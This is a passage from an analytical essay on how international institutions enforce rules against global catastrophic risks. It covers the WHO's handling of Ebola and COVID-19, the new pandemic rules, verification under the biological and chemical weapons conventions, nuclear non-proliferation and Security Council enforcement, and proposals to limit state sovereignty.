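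The WHO had also cut its emergency response unit by nearly two thirds before the epidemic, according to *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a comparison of four international reviews (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016). The WHO's members share the blame for its lack of money. Their compulsory dues supplied less than a quarter of its budget, and donors restricted most of the rest to purposes they chose. In May 2015, while the epidemic continued, members declined to raise the dues by 5 percent.

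Governments alone were responsible for other failures. By November 2014, only 64 of 193 states had said they had the capacities that the Regulations required for detecting and responding to outbreaks. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not replied. The true number may be lower than 64, because states assessed themselves. Some authorities in the affected region at first denied having cases or understated how many they had. More than 40 countries then restricted travel or trade beyond what the WHO had advised, and very few of them told the WHO.

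Those restrictions discourage the next country from reporting an outbreak. Suppose a prompt report would cost a government 2 billion dollars in lost trade and tourism, and bring it foreign help worth 1.2 billion. It would be 800 million dollars better off keeping quiet and hoping the outbreak died out. With an insurance payment of 1 billion dollars, it would instead be 200 million dollars better off reporting, and the panel suggested insurance of this kind. The World Bank later created a scheme to pay countries during pandemics, but its conditions were so strict that money for COVID-19 became available only in April 2020. The Bank closed the scheme in 2021.

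The international response grew quickly once powerful governments felt threatened. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* reports that in September 2014 the Security Council declared the epidemic a threat to international peace and security, the United States sent about 3,000 military personnel to Liberia, and the UN set up its first emergency health mission. The panel thought the UN mission had attracted money and attention but had co-ordinated the work less well. The American effort was also late. US forces built eleven treatment centres in Liberia, but these treated only 28 Ebola patients in total because cases were already falling when they opened. Local people had done much to slow the disease by changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

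### The first months of COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019. The WHO learned of it from public sources on 31 December and asked China for details the next day. Chinese officials supplied them on 3 January, after the Regulations' 24-hour deadline. Several Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genetic sequence days before a Chinese scientist published it on 11 January without official permission.

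The Director-General first convened the emergency committee on 22 January, but its members disagreed, and he did not declare an emergency until 30 January. *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO members had requested, concluded that the procedures for reporting and declaring an emergency were much too slow. According to the news site Medical Brief, the panel thought the WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January.

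The panel was at least as critical of governments. It called February 2020 a "lost month", in which too many countries waited to see what would happen instead of trying to contain the virus. Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) reports that the panel found governments had not understood that the declaration was the strongest warning the WHO could give. Many then competed for protective equipment and medicines instead of preparing their hospitals.

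The month of inaction after the declaration probably did more harm than the delay in making it. If infections double every five days, they roughly triple in eight days but multiply 64 times in thirty. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and many did not act after the one on 30 January. Some governments acted without waiting for a declaration. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December.

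Being well equipped was not enough either. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an assessment by independent researchers, ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had high COVID-19 death rates for rich countries. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws, but could not measure whether leaders would use them in time.

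Reviewers disagreed about whether the rules themselves were at fault. A separate committee that examined the Regulations blamed states' failure to carry them out more than their design, according to WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). Both explanations fit part of the record, since China's late reply broke an existing rule, but no rule obliged European governments to prepare their hospitals in February.

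The independent panel did not specifically blame China or the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, whom the United States had accused of deferring to Beijing. Lawrence Gostin, lead author of the Ebola comparison, considered this a weakness of the panel's report. The panel depended on governments to answer its questions, which may have made it cautious.

The two epidemics also show how hard it would be to write enforceable rules on travel. The 2015 panel wanted the WHO to consider sanctions against states that imposed unjustified travel bans. Gulf News' *WHO should have declared COVID-19 emergency sooner* reports that the 2021 panel counted the lack of travel restrictions among the failures of early 2020. If the WHO had gained the power to punish travel bans after Ebola, it might have punished Australia and New Zealand, which barred most travellers from China in early February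 2020 and kept their death rates low.

### Who eradicated smallpox

The WHO achieved its greatest success, the eradication of smallpox, without the power to compel anyone. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and WHO members agreed the following year, but progress was slow until they approved a larger programme in 1966. Its budget of 2.4 million dollars a year passed by only two votes. The larger programme began in 1967, the last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

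| Contributor | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| WHO | A common plan, a small co-ordinating staff, tests of vaccine quality, case reports, and outside experts to confirm that the disease had gone |
| Soviet Union | The original proposal and about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine |
| United States | The programme's director, Donald Henderson, and money and staff for a campaign in 20 African countries |
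| Affected countries | Most of the health workers, and about 200 million of the 300 million dollars spent |

The smallpox campaign at first relied on vaccinating whole populations. In late 1966, health workers in eastern Nigeria were short of vaccine, so they searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This broke the chain of infection with far fewer doses. The WHO spread the method to other countries. In India, more than 100,000 workers went from house to house looking for cases.

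Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop its spread, so both superpowers had reason to help poorer countries. The Soviet Union, for example, had eliminated the disease at home but had new outbreaks when travellers brought it in. Some governments still hid cases. Somali officials did so in 1976, and the campaign had to contain a large epidemic there the next year.

Smallpox was also unusually suited to eradication. It produced a visible rash, had no animal host and rarely spread before symptoms appeared, and one dose of vaccine gave years of protection. COVID-19 had none of these advantages. Governments also had only weeks to stop it from spreading around the world, compared with the ten years health workers had to find the last smallpox cases.

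### New rules after COVID-19

WHO members have since amended the Regulations and written a new treaty. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, and these took effect in September 2025. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert for a disease that is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupts society. Each party must name a national authority to co-ordinate its work under the Regulations. A new financial mechanism, which has no fund of its own, will help poorer countries to find money. A new committee of the parties will help states to comply but cannot punish them.

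Governments did not accept the most important changes the reviewers wanted. The 2021 panel had asked for WHO investigators with the power to go quickly to the site of an outbreak and publish what they found. Under the amended Regulations, the WHO still has to offer help and wait for an answer. The 2015 panel had suggested a lower level of alert to draw attention to outbreaks sooner, but members rejected a similar proposal during the negotiations.

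Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would accept the amendments once they had it. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy appear to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. It is unclear what legal effect the Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency would have for states that have not accepted the term.

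The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its parties will have to improve their defences against outbreaks and co-operate on research, production and supplies. Opponents had claimed that the agreement would let the WHO order lockdowns, so negotiators added a clause under which it gives the WHO no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. The clause explicitly covers travel bans, compulsory vaccination and lockdowns.

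The clause addressed a fear that had little basis in the draft, since the WHO's emergency advice was already non-binding. It may have made the agreement easier to adopt, but it also means that the WHO could not have used the agreement to make any government act in February 2020.

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force because governments have not finished its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products made from them. States can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu virus to the WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The annex is meant to settle the complaint behind that decision. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would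 aim to make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO. At least half of that share would be free.

Such an exchange would give states an incentive to report new viruses, which the Regulations do not provide. But each side wants certainty before it commits. Countries that expect to supply samples want a firm promise of vaccines, while companies and their host governments want fast access to samples without open-ended obligations.

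The Assembly expected to consider the annex in May 2026, but on 1 May the WHO (2026) announced that members needed more time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a calm but slow meeting in September, at which governments still disagreed about which pathogens to include, which laboratories and databases could take part, and how an advisory group should work. In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador who had helped lead the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Later that month, members said they would finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

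### The American withdrawal

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its members. The United States had already stopped funding the WHO and recalled its own staff.

Whether the withdrawal is legally complete is disputed. The university research group Observatorio Global UDLAP explains that the WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but that the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948. The WHO says the United States must first pay its debts. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the debt at 278 million dollars, while Rigby and Farge's *US withdraws from the World Health Organisation* (2026) puts it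 at 260 million. The American government has refused to pay, and the WHO has no way to collect the money.

Some of the American criticism resembles the reviews' findings. Both panels thought the WHO had been too slow, and the 2015 panel also thought it too reluctant to challenge its members. But the panels wanted governments to give the WHO more money and independence. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of amendments to strengthen the Regulations. After a change of president, it rejected the much weaker version that other states had accepted.

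The United States had provided about a fifth of the WHO's budget. The WHO cut its planned spending for 2026 and 2027 from 5.3 to 4.2 billion dollars, and in late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. Other members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent. The increase makes up only part of the loss, but it gives the WHO more money that donors can't restrict. The Ebola epidemic had already shown what could happen when the WHO cut its emergency staff in a budget crisis.

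### A ban without inspectors

Doctors can detect a natural epidemic by finding patients, but a secret weapons laboratory may leave no sign until someone uses what it makes or has an accident. The Biological Weapons Convention nevertheless has no independent body to check whether its 189 parties obey it, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated two decades later, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect member states.

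| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | About 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $2 million | Roughly €80 million |
| Declarations | Voluntary in practice; many parties send none | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| If one party suspects another | It may complain to the Security Council | It may request an inspection that the accused party must accept |

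The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox but also prepared it as a weapon. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected that the anthrax came from the plant, but nobody had the right to inspect it, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

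A complaint to the Security Council offers little help, because a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The lack of inspectors can also leave an innocent state unable to clear its name. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. The request failed because only China voted with Russia, but no neutral inspectors had examined the laboratories and published a finding that could have settled the matter.

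### Why the verification talks collapsed

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspections. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and created a new organisation to visit some of these sites and investigate suspected violations.

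In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not fix it. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a country determined to cheat, and that their visits could expose companies' trade secrets and the country's own defences against biological attack. In September, journalists revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. It described the work as defensive research, but inspectors might have asked awkward questions about it. Several other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but the American rejection ended the negotiations.

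The technical objection has some merit. A biological weapon can start from a single vial, whereas a large chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material and the plants to make it. A factory can also use the same tanks to grow a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector who finds nothing suspicious can't be sure that the site isn't used for weapons.

But inspectors can be useful without being certain. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. This helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors had unusually wide access, which the Security Council demanded after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Few governments would accept such access voluntarily, and the 2001 draft would have given inspectors much less.

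### What chemical inspections have achieved

OPCW inspectors have confirmed that member states destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Some of these states might have disarmed anyway, since the United States and Russia had agreed to cut their stockpiles before the convention took effect. But each could destroy its weapons with more confidence because inspectors were watching the others do the same.

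Inspectors have been much less successful at finding weapons that states hid. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

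Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. International teams removed or destroyed a large arsenal, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, while the country was at war. But Syria had kept some of its programme secret, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again.

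The convention also gives any party the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice. The accused state can't refuse, although it can protect some secrets. No party has ever used this right, perhaps because accusers fear that inspectors will find nothing or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

### The present negotiations

Parties to the biological convention set up a working group in December 2022 to consider compliance, verification and other ways to strengthen the treaty. They had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but were still negotiating in December 2026. In a video message to the group that month, Guterres said that the convention lacked a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for co-operation and a way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced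 biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover attacks on agriculture and materiel as well as risks from AI.

The American position has changed since 2001, at least in public. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the ban, using an AI system for verification. Software might help spot unusual purchases or unexplained outbreaks, but someone would still have to visit a suspicious laboratory to find out what it was doing.

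A body to review new science and a fund to help poorer countries would be easier to agree on than inspections, because neither would require a state to open its laboratories. They could help a willing government secure its laboratories and recognise an attack early, but would do little to expose a secret programme. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block even these steps. Their next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

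## Would enforcement powers solve the problem?

Nuclear weapons are the best available test of enforcement. Inspectors visit sites in most countries with nuclear facilities, and the Security Council can order sanctions or force against a state that it considers a threat. These powers have had some effect on weaker states, mostly when the great powers agreed. They have had almost no effect on the Council's five permanent members, which own more than nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads.

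### What the Security Council can order

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it can order every UN member to cut trade, transport or diplomatic relations with the state responsible. If it thinks such measures are not enough, it can use armed force. The Charter provides for governments to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement, but no government has ever signed such an agreement. The Council instead authorises willing states to fight, as it did in November 1990 after Iraq had occupied Kuwait. Sanctions also depend on governments, because national customs officers and banks have to apply them.

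A Security Council decision on enforcement needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though members have mostly ignored this duty. The duty does not cover votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly passed a similar text five days later by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly could only recommend a withdrawal.

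There is a reasonable case for the veto. Without it, a majority could commit the UN to war against a state with thousands of warheads and cause the disaster the Council exists to prevent. The founders also remembered the League of Nations, which the United States never joined and which Germany, Japan and Italy left. Abolishing the veto would not give the Council any new way to coerce a nuclear power. But permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies, including some that the Council could coerce.

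### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed to remove the veto on matters involving atomic weapons. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy, and in March a group led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, published a plan for it. The group thought that inspectors could not police national atomic industries, because the same plants could make either fuel or bomb material. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Any government found running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

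Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan in June 1946, added automatic punishment. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws.

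Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building some. Stalin also expected the new authority to have a pro-American majority, and he was already rushing to build a bomb. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, in the middle of the talks.

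At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Acheson had thought the clause on the veto needlessly provocative, because punishing a great power would mean war however the vote went. Dropping the clause might have made the talks less hostile, but it would not have settled who had to disarm or open up to inspection first.

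### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, was meant to prevent this without first disarming anybody. It recognises only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which also hold the veto in the UN Security Council.

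*Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) describes the treaty's "grand bargain". States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, states with them promise eventual disarmament, and all have a right to civilian nuclear energy. Only the first promise comes with compulsory inspections. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and the five nuclear-armed states it recognises can veto any Security Council attempt to enforce it. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, a paper on the treaty's latest review, argues that governments increasingly treat the promises as separate, although many states gave up nuclear weapons on the understanding that the nuclear-armed states would disarm.

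Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The American non-profit NTI credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. That probably gives the treaty itself too much credit, because many members had no wish for a bomb and others relied on American protection. Other treaties are hard to judge for the same reason. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled all six before joining the treaty in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and its white minority government was negotiating its way out of power. Still, inspections make it easier for a government to trust its neighbours' promises, which gives it less reason to want a bomb.

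The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the UN, carries out the inspections. Its staff compare a state's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movement of material between visits. For a long time they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been inspecting. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice, but states can choose whether to accept it.

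When a state fails to co-operate, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether the state has broken its obligations. No government has a veto on the Board, but the Board has few penalties of its own beyond withdrawing technical help, so its main recourse is to report the state to the Security Council.

### North Korea and Iran

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the treaty | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Member since 1970 |
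| Reported to the Security Council | 1993 and 2003 | 2006 and 2026 |
| UN sanctions | Since 2006 | From 2006 until the 2015 nuclear deal took effect, and again since 2025 |
| Foreign attacks on nuclear sites | None | 2025 and 2026 |
| Inspections at the end of 2026 | None since 2009 | Only at sites that the attacks did not damage |
| Nuclear weapons | Six tests and an estimated several dozen warheads | None known |

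Inspectors caught North Korea early, in 1992, when their samples showed that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused them access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The Council only urged North Korea to co-operate, since China opposed sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 over American accusations that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

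The Council imposed sanctions only after that. It voted unanimously for each new round until 2017, by which time it had banned North Korea's main exports and limited its oil imports. The sanctions severely damaged North Korean trade but did not stop the weapons programme. China, which accounts for most of that trade, feared North Korea's collapse more than its weapons. In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

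The Council had more success with Iran for a time. It demanded in 2006 that Iran halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. Those sanctions, together with much harsher American and European ones, helped bring about a 2015 deal. Iran accepted extra inspections and tight limits on enriching uranium, the process that turns it into reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material.

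The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal made sure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The deal had been failing since 2018, when the United States left it even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

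In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations over traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month, without authority from the Security Council. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, and ended inspections at the bombed sites. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending co-operation with the IAEA, partly because the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

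The IAEA had last counted 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. About 265 kilograms of that is uranium-235, the explosive form. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb, so the stock could supply about ten if Iran enriched it further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the material was still unaccounted for in November 2026, and that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous three months. The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes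 that more nuclear sites have come under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) also considers new sanctions unlikely. Iran's president has said the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

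Force set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but inspectors no longer know where the uranium is. The cases of Iran and North Korea also give other governments an incentive to leave the treaty and build weapons. North Korea did so and has not been attacked, while Iran was attacked even though it had stayed in the treaty and had no bomb. The comparison isn't exact, because North Korea can shell the South Korean capital with ordinary artillery and has China as an ally. But a government that feels threatened may give those differences little weight.

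### A law for every state

The Council has also used Chapter VII to make general rules. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, soon after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution, which no state had to sign or ratify, requires every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and to account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export.

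Most governments have since reported to the committee that oversees the resolution, and many have passed new laws. The committee offers help to those that fall behind but cannot punish them. The reports describe a country's laws but contain little information about whether its guards and customs officers do their jobs.

Several governments objected that fifteen states had written a law for every country without negotiating it with the others. Supporters replied that a treaty would have taken years, and that a single state with weak controls could have supplied terrorists in the meantime. The Council could act quickly because no permanent member wanted terrorists to have such weapons, and because the resolution does not restrict the five permanent members' own arsenals. The Council could plausibly use the same method to require basic security at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses,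 but it would find it much harder to restrict research that a permanent member valued.

### What nuclear powers accept for themselves

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it roughly every five years. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

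The disagreement over Iran drew attention away from cuts the five nuclear-weapon states had already made to the draft. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), they removed calls to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to discuss the subject urgently, along with milder requests for openness about their arsenals. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, likewise thinks the dispute concealed the draft's other shortcomings.

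An agreed text might not have changed much. In 2000 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference adopted thirteen steps towards disarmament, including preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. The failure to agree a text in 2026 also leaves every member's legal duties unchanged. It matters more as a sign of how little the five recognised nuclear-weapon states now feel they must offer in return for other states' restraint.

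Moscow and Washington negotiated the most important limits on existing arsenals between themselves. The last of these treaties, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that there were still no talks on a replacement at the end of September.

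In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. Such a statement is welcome, but it does not limit any country's weapons.

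Many states without nuclear weapons have lost patience. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) adds that members agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

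Supporters hope the ban will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. Nuclear-armed governments answer that deterrence has kept the peace and that a ban does nothing about rivals who ignore it. The point about rivals has some force, but the claim about deterrence is harder to establish, because luck may also partly explain the long period without nuclear war.

### Rewriting the Charter

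Some reformers conclude that the UN needs stronger powers. In *The Challenges of the 21st Century*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) argue that the UN and its agencies often fail because they lack authority or money, or don't know what to do. They want enforceable international law. On climate change, for example, they point out that no institution can make countries give up income from fossil fuels or can decide how to share the cost.

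The most ambitious version is a world legislature. In 1958 the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a General Assembly that could pass binding laws on disarmament, with a world police force and no veto. They wanted countries with larger populations to have more votes. Today each state has one vote, so the 129 smallest members could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than a tenth of humanity. China, India and the United States would be very unlikely to accept binding laws on those terms. But if votes followed population alone, China and India would together have more than a third of them, which would worry many other states.

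All five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter, so each can block the abolition of its own veto. Reformers can point out that permanent members have ratified a change they did not at first support, but that change left the veto untouched. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by 1965. To give up the veto, a permanent member would have to accept that other states could order sanctions or war against it.

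Falk and Lopez-Claros (2024), in *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks in the 21st Century*, suggest that major reform could begin with a few governments, mostly of middle-income countries, that have started to talk about it. These governments could agree on stricter rules for themselves without waiting for the Security Council's five permanent members. They would then face the same difficulty as the nuclear ban treaty, whose members don't own nuclear weapons.

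### Duties that tighten after a warning

Governments might accept strict duties more readily if these applied only in an emergency. Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, proposes such duties in The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*. A panel of experts or government representatives could declare by a qualified majority that an existential risk had become urgent. Kohler calls a risk urgent if the cost of reducing it is rising rapidly or it is about to become unmanageable. Each member would then have to act against the danger on its own territory and ask for help if it could not cope. If a member refused, the others could take any lawful action to compel it.

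Kohler concedes that existing international law would not allow much of this compulsion, and that a new treaty cannot override an older one unless all the older one's parties agree. He therefore suggests that whenever governments revise ordinary agreements, such as those on trade, they add a clause allowing a state to suspend its obligations to a partner that fails to act against an urgent existential risk. One large economy could start spreading such clauses without waiting for a world treaty.

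The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for duties that tighten later. A large enough majority of its members can set stricter limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind even members who voted against them. In practice, members have decided by consensus. They had also agreed on which chemicals were dangerous, and scientists could measure the damage.

A declaration that one country's laboratory or weapons programme was an urgent danger would be far more contentious. The accused state would attack the panel's evidence or leave the treaty. Japan, for example, left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 after the majority refused to let commercial whaling resume. If the panel waited for indisputable evidence, it might act too late. A large economy could also misuse the clauses to escape trade obligations it disliked, so someone other than the state imposing the penalty would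 have to decide whether the conditions had been met.

### Limits on sovereignty

*What if states don't listen?*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, says that people who work on existential risk have remedies for governments that don't understand a danger, can't afford to reduce it or see no benefit in doing so, but none for governments that refuse. It therefore proposes research on restricting a state's right to be left alone when its conduct endangers humanity.

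One of its examples is Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples. But forcing Indonesia to share them would not have addressed its fair complaint about access to vaccines.

The essay also considers the objection that great powers might ignore the restrictions. It replies that the United States and China have often accepted defeat in trade disputes, but this reply was stronger before the United States stopped the WTO's appeals body from working. Another objection is that only poor countries would be punished. The essay answers that unequal justice would be better than none if it prevented a catastrophe. This may be true of a single emergency, but a state that expects unequal treatment has more reason to hide its work and to acquire weapons that deter intervention.

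Past interventions support the worry that limited powers will grow. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without clear authority from the Council, citing weapons of mass destruction that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. In 2011 the Council authorised force in Libya to protect civilians, but the NATO campaign went on to help rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China cited Libya when they later vetoed resolutions on Syria. The essay argues that governments could still accept narrow limits on dangerous technology, just as they accepted human rights law and the laws of war without creating a world government. Most states would probably want much clearer limits on the use of force before agreeing.

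### Bostrom's vulnerable world

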